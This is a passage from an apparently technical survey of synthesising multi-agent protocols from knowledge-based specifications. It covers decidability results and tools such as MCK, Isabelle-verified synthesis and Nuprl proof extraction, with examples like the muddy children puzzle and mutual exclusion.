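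If agents have a clock or perfect recall and the tests do not mention time, the theorem guarantees an implementation, but that implementation may be too large to build. A single agent with perfect recall in an environment of $n$ states only needs to track the set of states compatible with its observations so far. There are at most $2^n$ such sets, so a finite machine can do this. When several agents have perfect recall, each may have to track what the others know about what it knows, and the amount of history this requires may be unlimited. Huang and van der Meyden therefore restricted their synthesis tool to programs that terminate. If the tests do mention time, an implementation is no longer guaranteed to exist. For a single agent with perfect recall, *Synthesis from Knowledge-Based Specifications* gives an algorithm that finds an implementation if there is one. It rewrites the program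 as an epistemic specification in which each action is possible exactly when its test is true.

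## Which knowledge specifications can a machine satisfy, and which can an algorithm solve?

Like a knowledge-based program, an epistemic specification can obey every law of S5 and still have no machine that satisfies it. Some specifications, for example, require a state of knowledge that no machine of the intended kind can be in. For some classes of specifications, no algorithm can tell in every case whether a suitable machine exists, even though many specifications in the class may have one.

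### A state that Alice cannot be in

Fagin and colleagues illustrated unattainable knowledge with two robots, Alice and Bob, which observe their environment and then send each other honest messages. Let $p$ be a fact that completely describes one state of the environment. If only the weather in San Francisco matters, $p$ could be "it is raining in San Francisco". Suppose that Alice does not know whether $p$ is true, but knows that one of two things holds: either $p$ is true and Bob knows it, or $p$ is false and Bob does not know that it is false. In symbols,

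$$\neg K_A p \wedge \neg K_A \neg p \wedge K_A\big((p \wedge K_B p) \vee (\neg p \wedge \neg K_B \neg p)\big).$$

This formula is consistent with S5, but the following argument shows that Alice can't be in this state.

Suppose $p$ is false. Then neither robot knows that it is false, because Alice is undecided and what she knows about Bob is true. Bob can honestly send the message "I don't know $p$". This rules out Alice's first alternative, so she concludes that $p$ is false. But two robots cannot discover that $p$ is false just by talking if neither had any knowledge of it beforehand. So $p$ is true. The same reasoning applies at every point where Alice has this local state, so by definition she knows $p$. This contradicts the assumption that she doesn't.

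The step about talking relies on the fact that when people pool their clues, they exclude only possibilities that at least one of them had already excluded. They can still learn something new this way. Suppose Alice knows that a playing card is red and Bob knows that it is not a heart. Alice has excluded both black suits and Bob has excluded hearts, so together they know that the card is a diamond, which neither knew alone.

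Fagin and colleagues proved that this holds in general under three conditions, for an environment that stays the same throughout a run:

- Neither robot forgets anything.
- The environment determines which first observations each robot can make, and any possible observation by one can occur together with any possible observation by the other.
- The environment has no effect on what happens afterwards, including whether messages arrive.

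To prove this, suppose neither robot can exclude the environment $e$ on its own. Then Alice's present local state also occurs in some run where the environment is $e$. Since she forgets nothing, she made the same first observation in that run as in the actual one, so this observation is possible in $e$. The same is true of Bob's first observation. By the second condition, the two observations can occur together in $e$. By the third, everything that has happened since could also have happened in $e$, leaving both robots in their present local states. So even their combined information does not exclude $e$.

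Conversely, any state of knowledge with this property, which Fagin and colleagues called the *pasting condition*, occurs in some system that meets the three conditions. If a system has to meet only two of the three, every state of knowledge that S5 permits can occur.

### Three ways to make it possible

Alice can reach the forbidden state if $p$ is the statement that the communication line between the two robots is working. Suppose it is working, and Alice sends "hello". Bob receives the message, so he knows $p$, but Alice does not know whether it arrived. She does know that if the line is dead, Bob can't tell, because for all he knows, she sent nothing. This is the state the formula describes. The argument against it fails because Bob's "I don't know $p$" could not reach Alice over a dead line.

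The argument still fails if Bob has a separate, reliable line for his replies. Let $p$ now mean only that the line from Alice to Bob is working. Alice's "hello" again puts her in the forbidden state, and this time Bob's reply would reach her. But the robots can learn something that neither knew before, because a message's arrival is evidence about the line. In both examples the environment affects which messages arrive, so both violate the third condition.

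In the last example a robot can forget. Alice knows that Bob never forgets that $p$ is true, but may forget that it is false. In fact $p$ is true and Bob knows it. He tells her "I know whether $p$ is true", and then "I don't know that $p$ is false". Alice cannot tell whether Bob knows that $p$ is true, or knew that it was false and forgot between the two messages. Fagin and colleagues pointed out that a finite-state machine is the standard example of an agent that forgets.

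It also matters that the first observations are independent. Suppose that whenever $p$ is true, exactly one of the two robots hears a bell, and neither does otherwise. If Alice hears nothing, then either $p$ is true and Bob heard the bell, or $p$ is false and Bob cannot rule out that she heard it. She is then in the forbidden state even though no one has sent a message.

Ideal sensors that report on a fixed scene over a reliable channel meet all three conditions, so a designer who assumes such sensors has to check more than S5. The restriction may not apply to a robot with little memory or an unreliable radio, though a particular machine can still have other limits.

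### Synthesis as a game

A designer would like an algorithm that determines whether a suitable machine exists. Alonzo Church posed this problem for digital circuits in 1957 and again in the early 1960s, with specifications written in a logic about infinite sequences of inputs and outputs. Büchi and Landweber solved it in 1969 by treating it as an infinite game, and Rabin gave another solution in 1972 using automata that read infinite trees.

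Early work on temporal logic took a different approach. *Synthesis of Communicating Processes from Temporal Logic Specifications* (Manna and Wolper, 1981) derives the part of a concurrent program that coordinates its processes. In one example, two processes must never be in their critical sections at the same time. The specification requires the coordinator, after accepting "begin" from one process, to refuse "begin" from the other until the first has sent "end". The algorithm tests whether all the requirements can hold together. If they can, it constructs a graph of sequences that satisfy them, and this graph becomes the coordinator.

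This works for a *closed* system, in which the specification covers every participant. Manna and Wolper's specification also requires each process to send "end" after "begin". But a machine in an *open* system must satisfy its specification whatever its environment does, so it isn't enough that some run satisfies it. For example, suppose a lamp must be lit exactly when a doorbell will ring at the next tick. Many runs satisfy this, but no machine can guarantee it, because a visitor can look at the lamp before deciding whether to ring.

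In 1989 Pnueli and Rosner, and independently Abadi, Lamport and Wolper, returned to the idea of a game, and Dill took the same view. At each tick the environment chooses an input and the machine chooses an output. The machine wins if the resulting infinite run satisfies the specification. A specification is *realizable* if the machine has a winning strategy, which is a rule for choosing each output from what the machine has seen so far, such that the machine wins whatever the environment does.

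Such a strategy forms an infinite tree. Each node stands for a history of inputs, its label gives the machine's output, and it has one branch for each possible next input. A *tree automaton* is a finite device that reads such a tree from the root down and sends a copy of itself along each branch. One can build an automaton that accepts exactly the trees in which every path from the root satisfies the specification. An algorithm can then decide whether the automaton accepts any tree and, if it does, extract a finite-state machine from an accepted tree.

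### Adding one agent's uncertainty

The tree is less informative when the agent sees only part of its environment. Each node then stands for a history of observations, which many different runs may share. Its label gives the agent's action after those observations, but not what else could be true. The automaton could compute the possible present states as it moves down the tree. But if the specification mentions knowledge of the future, such as "the agent knows that the door will eventually open", its truth depends on every continuation of every run that shares the node. Those continuations lie on different branches, and the copies of the automaton that read them cannot exchange information.

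In *Synthesis from Knowledge-Based Specifications*, Ron van der Meyden and Moshe Vardi solved this problem for one agent with perfect recall by adding the missing information to the tree's labels. Each node's label contains the agent's permitted actions and a *knowledge set* of pairs $(X,s)$, where $s$ is a state the environment may now be in and $X$ assigns true or false to every subformula of the specification. Several pairs may share a state, because a state can have different futures. The agent knows $\varphi$ at a node if $X$ makes $\varphi$ true in every pair in that node's knowledge set.

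The labels are only claims, so the tree has to pass several checks:

- The pairs at the first observation make the whole specification true, and their states are initial states. Every initial state appears under the observation it produces.
- Every state in a label agrees with the latest observation.
- Every later state follows from a state at the parent node by a permitted action, and every state that can follow appears at the appropriate child.
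- For every pair there is a run down the tree that starts in its state and gives the subformulas exactly the truth values in $X$.
- Every run down the tree has a matching pair.

Specifications that mention alternative futures need two more checks. The theorem is that a specification is realizable exactly when some labelled tree passes all the checks. If a suitable protocol exists, the runs it generates supply the labels. If a tree passes the checks, induction on the structure of the formula shows that the claims about knowledge in its labels are correct, so its actions form a suitable protocol.

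An example from the same work shows what the labels do. A switch is on or off, and a faulty light indicates its position. If the light is on, the switch is on, but if the light is off, the switch may be on or off. The agent sees only the light and can either toggle the switch or do nothing. If it does nothing while the switch is on, a timer may turn the switch off. The specification requires the agent always to know whether the switch is on.

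Suppose the switch starts on. If the agent does nothing and then sees a dark light, its knowledge set contains states with the switch on and states with it off, so the specification fails. If the agent toggles at every tick, the switch is on at even times and off at odd times, and the states in each knowledge set agree on its position. The agent keeps its knowledge by toggling, which prevents the timer from causing uncertainty. But if the switch may start in either position, a dark light at time 0 leaves both possible before the agent has acted, so the specification is unrealizable.

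A tree automaton can carry out the checks. Most of them compare a node only with its children. To check that a pair has a matching run, the automaton guesses a run and follows it. To check that every run has a matching pair, van der Meyden and Vardi first built an automaton that searches for a run without one, and then reversed its verdict. The whole procedure takes time

$$2^{O(|E|)} \cdot 2^{2^{O(|\psi|)}},$$

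where $|E|$ is the size of the environment and $|\psi|$ is the length of the specification. With a bound of $2^{2^n}$, a specification one symbol longer squares the bound. The switch example has three states and a specification with six subformulas, which gives $3 \cdot 2^6 = 192$ possible pairs and about $6 \times 10^{57}$ sets of pairs, although most of them contain contradictions.

The double exponential is unavoidable, since Pnueli and Rosner had already shown that purely temporal specifications need it in the worst case, even if the machine sees everything. Adding knowledge operators therefore does not make the worst case substantially worse for a single agent.

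### What the finished machine knows

If a solution exists, the algorithm produces a finite-state machine, even though the specification refers to knowledge with perfect recall. The machine for the switch needs only one state, in which it always toggles. An observer who counts the ticks can work out the switch's position. But the machine's state is the same at every tick, so if the definition of knowledge is applied to that state alone, the machine does not know the position.

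Whether this matters depends on what the designer wants the knowledge for. If the designer only wants the right behaviour, the one-state machine is enough. But van der Meyden and Vardi also considered a nuclear reactor whose controller must know when radiation is critical so that it can tell the operator. A controller that merely behaves as if it knew would be useless there.

Van der Meyden and Vardi add announcements to the machine's actions and require it to announce a fact exactly when an agent with perfect recall would know it. A machine can meet this requirement only if its states keep the relevant information, so the switch controller needs at least two states. The algorithm for one agent still applies, and the designer can remove the announcements afterwards without changing the states. Van der Meyden and Vardi left open whether an algorithm can decide directly if some finite machine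 satisfies a specification about what can be known from its own states.

### Two agents that cannot see each other's inputs

The general problem is undecidable for two agents, even when the specification doesn't mention knowledge. Pnueli and Rosner proved this in 1990 for two processes that receive different inputs and cannot communicate.

A standard proof makes the two processes simulate a computer. A *configuration* is a complete description of the computer's memory and position in its program. Each process receives private requests, and after its $n$th request it must output the $n$th configuration, one symbol at a time. A temporal formula cannot count requests without limit, but it needs to check only two kinds of history. If both processes receive their requests together, their answers must be the same. If one process is exactly one request ahead, its answer must be the configuration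 that follows the other's.

Neither process can see the other's requests, so neither can tell when its answer will be checked, and each must always answer correctly. The first answer must be the computer's initial configuration, and each later answer must follow from the one before. The formula also forbids any answer in which the computer has halted. The specification is therefore realizable exactly when the computer runs forever, and no algorithm can decide that for all computers. The proof depends on keeping the requests separate, because a single agent that received both sequences could choose incorrect answers that still pass the comparison.

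The problem is decidable for a *pipeline*, in which only the first process receives external input and each process sends messages to the next. In 2005 Finkbeiner and Schewe showed that, for processes with fixed connections, the problem is decidable if and only if the connections contain no *information fork*. *Distributed Synthesis for Parameterized Temporal Logics* (2017) describes a fork as a flow of information from the environment to two processes, each of which receives something hidden from the other. According to *Symmetric Synthesis* (2017), if the processes must also be symmetric, the problem becomes undecidable even for some arrangements without a fork.

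### Broadcasts and hierarchies

Van der Meyden and Vardi conjectured that synthesis from knowledge and time would remain decidable for several agents in two kinds of environment. In one, agents communicate only by broadcasts, and in the other, they can be ranked by how much they observe. Van der Meyden and Wilke (2005), in *Synthesis of Distributed Systems from Knowledge-Based Specifications*, proved the conjecture for broadcasts and refuted it for rankings. These are the results for agents with perfect recall and specifications in linear temporal logic:

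| Agents | Specification about time only | Specification about time and knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | decidable | decidable |
| Several, broadcast | decidable | decidable |
| Several, hierarchical | decidable | undecidable, but decidable if knowledge occurs only positively |
| Several, no restriction | undecidable | undecidable |

In a *broadcast environment*, each agent has a private state that only it can see and only its own actions can change. There is also a shared state, and all agents always make the same observation of it. Bridge and Battleships are examples, because the players start with private information and then all see the same moves.

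The proof replaces all the agents with one. Each agent follows a deterministic protocol, so its initial private state and the broadcasts so far determine its current private state. The replacement agent sees only the broadcasts. At each step it chooses a table for every original agent, with one action for each of that agent's finitely many initial private states. A statement about what an original agent knows becomes a statement about what the replacement agent would know if it were told that agent's initial private state, such as a Bridge player's original hand. The algorithm for one agent then solves the problem. If the original agents could receive new private inputs along the way, the problem would be undecidable, because a specification could make every broadcast empty and so isolate the agents.

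In a *hierarchical environment*, one can order the agents so that if one of them cannot distinguish two states by observation, neither can the next. Three people with clearance for top-secret, secret and unclassified documents are an example. For specifications that concern only time, van der Meyden and Wilke eliminated the agents one by one, starting with the best informed. At each stage they built an automaton that accepts a plan for the remaining agents if the eliminated agent has some way to complete it. This works because the eliminated agent can always work out what the remaining agents have observed.

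Allowing the specification to mention knowledge makes the synthesis problem undecidable, even for two agents where one sees the entire state and the other sees nothing. It remains undecidable when the specification mentions only the blind agent's knowledge and that agent's protocol is already fixed, so that the designer only has to design the agent with complete information.

The blind agent causes the difficulty because, with perfect recall, it knows the time and nothing else about the run it is in. It knows $p$ at time 5 if and only if $p$ is true at time 5 in every possible run. Its knowledge operator therefore lets the specification compare all runs at a given moment, which ordinary temporal logic cannot do.

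Van der Meyden and Wilke used this to simulate a machine with counters. A counter's value is the number of different histories currently in a certain state, and it can grow without limit. The environment increases it by splitting one history into two, and the agent that sees everything decreases it by moving a history to a state for discarded ones. The specification tests whether a counter is zero by checking whether the blind agent knows that no history is in the counter's state. These counters may lose value at any time, but it is still undecidable whether such a machine can run forever from some starting value.

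The problem becomes decidable again if every knowledge operator in the specification is *positive*, meaning that it stands under an even number of negations. Each agent then announces which of the relevant facts it knows, and a purely temporal formula requires these claims to be true. An agent makes the same announcement in every run where it has the same observations, so if the claim is true in all of them, the agent knows it. But an agent may know a fact without announcing it, so this method cannot verify ignorance.

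"Halt only if you know that you are in the region" is a positive requirement, but "Halt whenever you know that you are in the region" is not, because it requires the agent to act when it has the knowledge. Some security requirements are also positive. Suppose that High can see everything Low sees, as well as a secret. An algorithm can decide whether the two can cooperate so that Low is certain to learn the secret eventually. The requirement that Low never learn the secret is not positive.

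These results also depend on the agents knowing each other's protocols, since the system contains only the runs those protocols generate. Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies under Hierarchical Information*, call this the informed semantics. Under the uninformed semantics, in which agents do not know each other's strategies, the hierarchical case is decidable. But the specification then means something different, because agents can no longer learn from each other's actions as the muddy children do.

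The order of the agents can also change during a run. *Hierarchical Information and the Synthesis of Distributed Strategies* (2015) gives decidable cases of this kind and allows agents to have incomparable information, provided this lasts for a bounded number of rounds.

### Messages that may not arrive

Bollig, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed LTL Synthesis under Arbitrary Message Adversaries*, showed that when messages can get lost, agents cannot avoid the problems of incomparable information just by telling each other everything. They considered two processes that communicate in rounds. Each message contains everything its sender has seen and received so far, and at least one of the two messages arrives in every round. Synthesis from temporal specifications is still undecidable, and the proof does not require private inputs.

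After one round there are three possibilities:

| Messages that arrive | Process 1 | Process 2 |
|---|---|---|
| only from 1 to 2 | hears nothing | hears from 1 |
| both | hears from 2 | hears from 1 |
| only from 2 to 1 | hears from 2 | hears nothing |

One of the processes has the same information in neighbouring rows, so it must produce the same output in both. Each further round splits every row into three, so after $r$ rounds there are $3^r$ histories in a line, with neighbours still sharing one process's view. A temporal formula can examine only one history at a time, but the shared views let its constraints link each history to the next all along the line. Bollig and colleagues used the line to store the counters of a simulated machine. To store the value $c$, the processes mark a fraction $3^{-c}$ of the histories. The value can grow without limit because the line keeps getting longer.

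Acknowledgements can make synthesis decidable. Bérard, Bollig and others (2022) assume that both processes immediately know which messages got through, and also allow rounds where no message arrives. They show that synthesis is then decidable exactly when the number of consecutive rounds without any delivery is bounded. So if at least one message arrives in every round, the problem is decidable with acknowledgements and undecidable without them.

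Bollig and colleagues determined exactly when synthesis is decidable for links without acknowledgements, given any rule about possible deliveries that a finite automaton can express. They represent each infinite history of deliveries as a point between 0 and 1. The first round selects one third of the interval, the second selects one third of that third, and so on. Synthesis is decidable exactly when the points that the rule allows form a *nowhere dense* set, meaning that every interval contains a smaller interval without any of them. The line of histories then breaks into pieces of limited size, which cannot represent an unbounded counter.

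For example, if only messages from process 1 can get lost, each round removes one third of every remaining interval. This leaves a Cantor-like set, which is nowhere dense, so the problem is decidable. *Synthesis in Presence of Dynamic Links* (2020) had already given a quadruply exponential-time algorithm for a link that works either in both directions or in one fixed direction. The problem is also decidable if both messages are guaranteed to get through at least once in every ten rounds. A guarantee that the link will work perfectly from some unknown round onwards does not make the problem decidable, because it doesn't rule out any finite sequence of initial rounds.

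The condition holds exactly when the processes can repeatedly solve *consensus* in bounded time, meaning that after any history, there is a limit on how many rounds they need to agree on one of their two proposals. They can then also agree on a process whose information has reached the other, so they recover a ranking by information, though it is delayed and the leader may change.

Bollig and colleagues' specifications describe inputs, outputs and deliveries, but not knowledge. Their undecidability result also holds for any richer specification language. The cases they show to be decidable may become undecidable when knowledge operators are added, since these operators already make the hierarchical case undecidable.

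## What have automatic synthesis tools built?

Researchers have built a few tools that construct programs from statements about what agents must know. These tools restrict the problem to avoid the undecidable cases. Some handle only programs that stop after a fixed number of steps or whose structure the designer has already supplied, and others require a person to guide a proof. The examples are small, with about ten agents in the largest.

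### Replacing knowledge tests by conditions on variables

In 2013 Huang and van der Meyden presented what they called the first practical tool for implementing knowledge-based programs automatically. It extends MCK, a model checker for the logic of knowledge. The designer describes the environment and writes a knowledge-based program for each agent, using only variables with finitely many values. The tool then replaces each knowledge test in these programs with an ordinary condition on the variables the agent can observe.

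The tool handles only programs without loops whose tests do not mention time, for agents with a clock or perfect recall. Each such program has exactly one implementation, and the tool builds it forward from the start, as the proof of uniqueness does:

1. It replaces each knowledge test with a new variable, labelled with the test and the step at which it occurs. The same test at two different steps gets two variables, since it may need two different conditions.
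2. It computes $S_0$, the set of possible initial states.
3. At step $k$, it finds the states in $S_k$ where each test is true. What an agent knows at step $k$ depends only on what it observes, so the tool can write the result as a condition on observable variables.
4. It runs all the programs for one step from every state in $S_k$, using the conditions it has just found. The results form $S_{k+1}$, and the tool returns to step 3.

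In the muddy children puzzle with two children, Ann and Ben, at least one is muddy, so there are three initial states. If Ann sees that Ben is clean, she must be muddy. If she sees that he is muddy, she could be either. So at the first question, the tool replaces "Ann knows whether she is muddy" with "Ben is clean". It then runs one step, adding the children's answers to the three states. Ann can now tell all three apart by what she saw and what Ben answered, so the second test becomes "true". Ben never answers yes when he is clean, because he then sees that Ann is muddy. The tool can therefore give the condition whichever value keeps the formula short for that combination.

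For perfect recall, the tool adds *history variables*, which store each observation at each step, and then applies the clock method to the enlarged program.

The sets $S_k$ can be huge, so MCK stores each one as a *binary decision diagram* rather than a list of members. The diagram is a graph that tests variables in a fixed order and shares any parts that would repeat. For example, a full decision tree over the variables $a$, $b$ and $c$ has eight leaves, but the diagram for "exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true" needs only three tests and two leaves. MCK can combine these diagrams directly. Their size depends heavily on the order of the variables, and some sets have no small diagram.

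Huang and van der Meyden compared their tool with DEMO, a checker that lists every state explicitly. DEMO does not synthesise programs, but it can solve a closely related checking problem for the muddy children. These are the running times in seconds:

| Children | MCK, clock | DEMO | MCK, perfect recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 71 | 13 |
| 7 | 6.3 | 897 | 59 |
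| 8 | 9.1 | 9,995 | 96 |
| 9 | 20 | over 36,000 | 484 |
| 10 | 57 | not given | 1,240 |

DEMO implicitly computes the perfect-recall solution, so the last column is the fairer comparison. With eight children, MCK is about a hundred times faster than DEMO. But with ten children, the perfect-recall computation still takes over 20 minutes, even though there are only 1,023 initial states.

The second experiment was harder. Agents in a ring may crash at any time, and the leader is the highest-numbered agent that has not crashed. An agent far from the leader cannot learn of a crash at once, so each agent keeps a *presumed leader*, the highest-numbered agent that it considers a possible leader, and sends this number to its neighbour. With three agents and a clock, synthesis took 28 seconds for eight steps and 36 seconds for ten. With perfect recall, eight steps took 26,625 seconds, more than seven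 hours, and nine steps took more than ten hours. Perfect recall is probably slow here because of the history variables, since each step adds another copy of every observation. The number of runs is not the cause, because the times at which agents crash, if they do, determine the run, which gives only $9^3 = 729$ runs of eight steps.

Starting from the synthesised program for the ring, Huang and van der Meyden worked out by hand when an agent knows that the leader is not agent 3. An agent knows this if it knew it already, if it receives a message whose route shows that agent 3 has crashed, if it hears from an agent that has already ruled agent 3 out, or if a special message reveals that agent 3 failed in the first step. They used MCK to confirm that this list was complete for three agents, and then put the conditions into a protocol that runs forever. In that protocol, no surviving agent's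 presumed leader is ever lower than the real one, and all survivors agree on the real leader within two steps of the last crash. The synthesis tool could not have produced this protocol, because the protocol contains a loop.

### Filling the gaps in a protocol

A year later, in *Symbolic Synthesis for Epistemic Specifications with Observational Semantics*, Huang and van der Meyden considered agents that rely only on their current observation. For such agents, a knowledge-based program may have several implementations or none, and the forward construction no longer works. They also allowed a more general input, an *epistemic protocol specification*, which consists of a program template with some conditions left blank and formulas about knowledge and time that the completed program must satisfy.

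Automatic synthesis has been tried on mutual exclusion, in which several agents share a resource, such as a printer, that only one may use at a time. Each agent moves from waiting to trying, then to its critical section, where it uses the resource, and then back to waiting. The template leaves blank the condition $x_i$ under which agent $i$ may enter its critical section. One formula requires $x_i$ to be true exactly when agent $i$ knows that no other agent will be in its critical section at the next step. Another requires that every agent that starts trying eventually enters its critical section.

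The tool treats the blank conditions as unknowns in a model-checking problem. For each agent and each observation it could make, the tool adds a true-or-false variable for whether the condition holds at that observation. Assigning values to all these variables describes a complete candidate program. The variables may start with any values but never change, so a single model contains the runs of every candidate. All the agents can observe the variables, because otherwise an agent running one candidate would consider runs of the others possible, and would know less than it does in the finished system. MCK finds the starting values for which all the formulas hold, and these values describe exactly the implementations.

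In the ring version, each agent sees a single bit, which starts at 0. When an agent leaves its critical section, it flips its own bit and its neighbour's. In one solution, agent 0 enters when its bit is 0 and the others enter when theirs is 1. With three agents, the bits go from 000 to 110, then to 101 and back to 000, so permission passes around the ring like a token. Each agent's entry rule can be any of four conditions on its bit, which gives $4^8 = 65{,}536$ candidates for eight agents. The tool processed them in 597 seconds and confirmed that the only solutions are those in which one agent starts with the token.

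In the broadcast version, every agent sees the state of all the others. Synthesis took 0.2 seconds for two agents and 194.2 seconds for three. Three agents with three states each have 27 joint states, so the tool needs 81 unknowns to describe the candidates. Four agents need 324 unknowns, and Huang and van der Meyden gave no running time for that case. They put the practical limit for this kind of model checking at hundreds of variables. In the worst case, the number of unknowns grows exponentially with the number of variables an agent can observe, so the method suits agents that observe few variables.

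For three agents the tool found six solutions, which differ only in which agent plays which role. In the printed solution, agent 0 has priority over agent 1, agent 1 over agent 2, and agent 2 over agent 0. If all three are trying to enter, agent 0 goes first. A fixed order would be unfair, because if agent 0 always went first and agent 1 second, those two could keep returning and agent 2 would never get in. With the circular order, agent 1 follows agent 0, and agent 2 goes next even if agent 0 has already come back.

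### Asking for less than full knowledge

The proof that these protocols never let two agents be in their critical sections at the same time uses only one direction of the condition on $x_i$, namely that if $x_i$ is true, then agent $i$ knows that no other agent will be in its critical section at the next step. If two agents were ever in their critical sections together, then at the first such moment at least one of them would have just entered. Its $x_i$ would have been true one step earlier, so it would have known that no other agent would be there now. What an agent knows is true, so this cannot happen.

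Dropping the converse gives the weaker kind of specification, which a robot that never halts also satisfies. An implementation then always exists, because setting every blank condition to "false" meets the requirement. In the printer example, this keeps the printer safe but prevents anyone from printing. Less extreme solutions can also waste knowledge, because an agent may ignore some of the observations that justify an action or act much later than it could.

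In *The complexity of approximations for epistemic synthesis (extended abstract)*, Huang and van der Meyden (2016) proposed a way to find better solutions among these. The designer puts the knowledge tests in order. The algorithm starts with a system that has more runs than the finished one, because agents may behave in many ways while their tests are undecided. It works out exactly when the first test is true in this larger system and fixes that condition in the program. This rules out some runs, so the algorithm evaluates the second test in a smaller system, and it repeats the process for the remaining tests.

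The method is safe because removing runs cannot destroy this kind of knowledge. If $p$ holds at every point of the larger system where an agent makes a certain observation, it still holds at the points that remain. The requirement can include statements about what other agents know and what must happen in every future, but not about what an agent does not know or what could happen in some future, because removing runs can make such statements false.

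Their example is a picnic that needs both wine and cheese. Alice and Bob cannot communicate, and each follows the rule "if you know that there will be wine, bring cheese; otherwise bring wine". This knowledge-based program has no implementation. If there were going to be wine, both would know it and bring cheese. If there weren't, neither would know there would be wine, so both would bring it.

Now suppose the algorithm deals with Alice first. Bob might do anything, so Alice does not know that there will be wine, and she brings some. When the algorithm then deals with Bob, Alice brings wine in every remaining run, so he knows there will be wine and brings cheese. If they have agreed on the order beforehand, each can work out the whole solution alone.

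The order in which the designer derives the agents' programs affects the outcome. For the two robots that approach each other on a track, Huang and van der Meyden derived robot A's program first. Robot B could then rely on A halting in time, and the result also implemented the original knowledge-based program. If the designer starts with B instead, B has to allow for an A that never halts, so B never knows that a step is safe, and it stays where it is. The robots don't collide in either case, but they end up much further apart when B's program is derived first.

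The remaining choice is which extra runs to include at each stage. Including only those that some complete program could produce would give the agents the most knowledge, but computing what they know would then be coNP-hard, so a fast algorithm is unlikely. The paper identifies two good compromises that take polynomial time when the environment is a list of states. In one, both branches of an undecided test stay open at every point. In the other, one branch is chosen at each point, but the choice can depend on the full state and its history, which a real agent cannot see. Neither is always closer to the finished system. Huang and van der Meyden reported no experiments with either, though they were implementing the first.

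### A synthesis algorithm with a checked proof

The output of a synthesis tool is correct by construction only if the tool itself has no errors. Gammie addressed this by developing a synthesis algorithm inside the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, which checked the proof that the algorithm is correct. Isabelle then translated the algorithm into executable Haskell code. Unlike the 2013 version of MCK, his algorithm accepts programs that run forever.

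He began with an ideal machine whose state, after any observations, is the set of all histories that the agent cannot tell apart from the real one. This machine implements the knowledge-based program, but it generally has infinitely many states, so the next step is to replace each set with a finite summary that still determines the result of every knowledge test.

With a clock, the summary is a pair of sets. One contains the states that the environment could be in at the current time, and the other contains those that also fit the agent's current observation. An environment with finitely many states has finitely many such pairs. The algorithm starts with the initial pairs and explores until it finds no new ones. The finished machine therefore doesn't need a clock that counts forever. In the halting robot's case, the set of possible positions grows for four steps and then stays the same, so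 the machine can stop counting.

The main theorem is that the machine permits exactly the same actions as the knowledge-based program on every history that can occur; it does not cover other histories. The theorem applies to any finite environment if the agents have clocks. For agents with perfect recall, Gammie covered the case of a single agent and the case of several agents who learn about each other only through broadcasts.

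He ran the algorithm on two examples, the halting robot and three muddy children, and reported no running times. The robot's track is infinite, so he cut it off at position 5, arguing informally that a robot that has reached position 5 can no longer succeed. The theorem covers the shortened track, but only this informal argument connects that track to the original. Verified tools typically have small gaps like this one, because a proof about the algorithm cannot show that the designer described the right environment.

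The machines are larger than necessary even after Gammie minimised them. He treated impossible observations as errors, whereas MCK can assign them whatever response gives the shortest condition. His program also lists sets of states explicitly. He suggested replacing the lists with decision diagrams, which would combine his proof with MCK's speed.

Gammie remarked that clocks alone cannot solve the muddy children puzzle in general, because the children have to remember earlier answers. But Huang and van der Meyden ran a clock version in which the children always see each other's foreheads and previous answers. In that version, if $k$ children are muddy, those children correctly first say yes in round $k$. What happens in later rounds may explain how both claims can hold. Suppose that only the latest answers are visible, and that two of four children are muddy. After round 3, every child's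 latest answer is yes. The same would be true if only one child were muddy, so a muddy child who sees one muddy forehead no longer knows whether their own is muddy.

### Extracting a protocol from a proof

All these tools need an environment with finitely many states. *Knowledge-Based Synthesis of Distributed Systems Using Event Structures* (Bickford, Constable and colleagues, 2011) avoids this restriction by deriving programs from proofs in Nuprl, a proof assistant.

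Nuprl uses a *constructive* logic, in which proving that something exists means constructing it. A proof that for every $x$ there is a $y$ with some property contains a function that computes $y$ from $x$. A proof that some program satisfies a specification contains such a program, which Nuprl can extract. A proof therefore can't simply assume "$p$ or not $p$"; it must contain evidence for one of the two and show which. Researchers had already used this method, without knowledge operators, to derive versions of Paxos, a protocol that lets computers agree on a value despite failures.

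The programs are *message automata*, which run on separate agents and communicate over links. There is no global clock. An execution consists of events, each of which records the agent, what happened (a local action or the receipt of a message), and the values involved. Each agent's events are in order, and sending a message comes before receiving it. Events with no such connection have no order. Bickford and colleagues added statements about knowledge to the logic that describes these events.

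Their example is the *sequence-transmission problem*, in which a sender has an endless sequence of bits and the receiver must eventually know each bit. Joseph Halpern and Lenore Zuck had solved it with knowledge-based programs that extend the single-bit program described earlier. The sender keeps sending a bit until it knows that the receiver knows that bit, then moves to the next. The receiver keeps reporting what it has learned until it knows that the sender has moved on.

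Different links lead to different ordinary protocols. If messages may overtake each other, the sender can number every bit and replace the test "the receiver knows bit 7" with "I have received an acknowledgement numbered 7". If a link can lose or repeat messages but always keeps them in order, the sender can label the bits alternately 0 and 1, as in the alternating-bit protocol. Two labels are enough because the messages in transit belong to at most two neighbouring bits. Halpern and Zuck showed that many such protocols implement their knowledge-based programs, so one proof explains why all of them work.

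Bickford and colleagues showed that one of these knowledge-based programs can be derived in Nuprl from a specification of what the receiver must come to know. The derivation ends with that program, and turning it into an ordinary protocol requires Halpern and Zuck's arguments, which Bickford's group proposed to express as proof tactics, or reusable proof procedures. They called the work a proof of concept and the system semi-automatic. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary specification in this logic has a program, so a person has to guide the proof, with help from a large library of lemmas and tactics.

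The table compares the tools on the largest examples with reported results. The approximation method is missing because it has no reported experiments.

| Tool | Input | Method | Output | Largest example | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCK, 2013 | knowledge-based programs without loops | forward construction with decision diagrams | a condition for each test and step | ten muddy children | 57 seconds with clocks, 21 minutes with perfect recall |
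| MCK, 2014 | template and epistemic formulas | model checking of all candidates at once | every implementation | eight agents in a ring | 10 minutes |
| Gammie | knowledge-based programs that may loop | verified search through finite summaries | a finite-state machine for each agent | three muddy children | none reported |
| Nuprl | epistemic specification | proof guided by a person | a knowledge-based program | one sender and one receiver, endless sequence | depends on the person |

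### Consensus and road junctions

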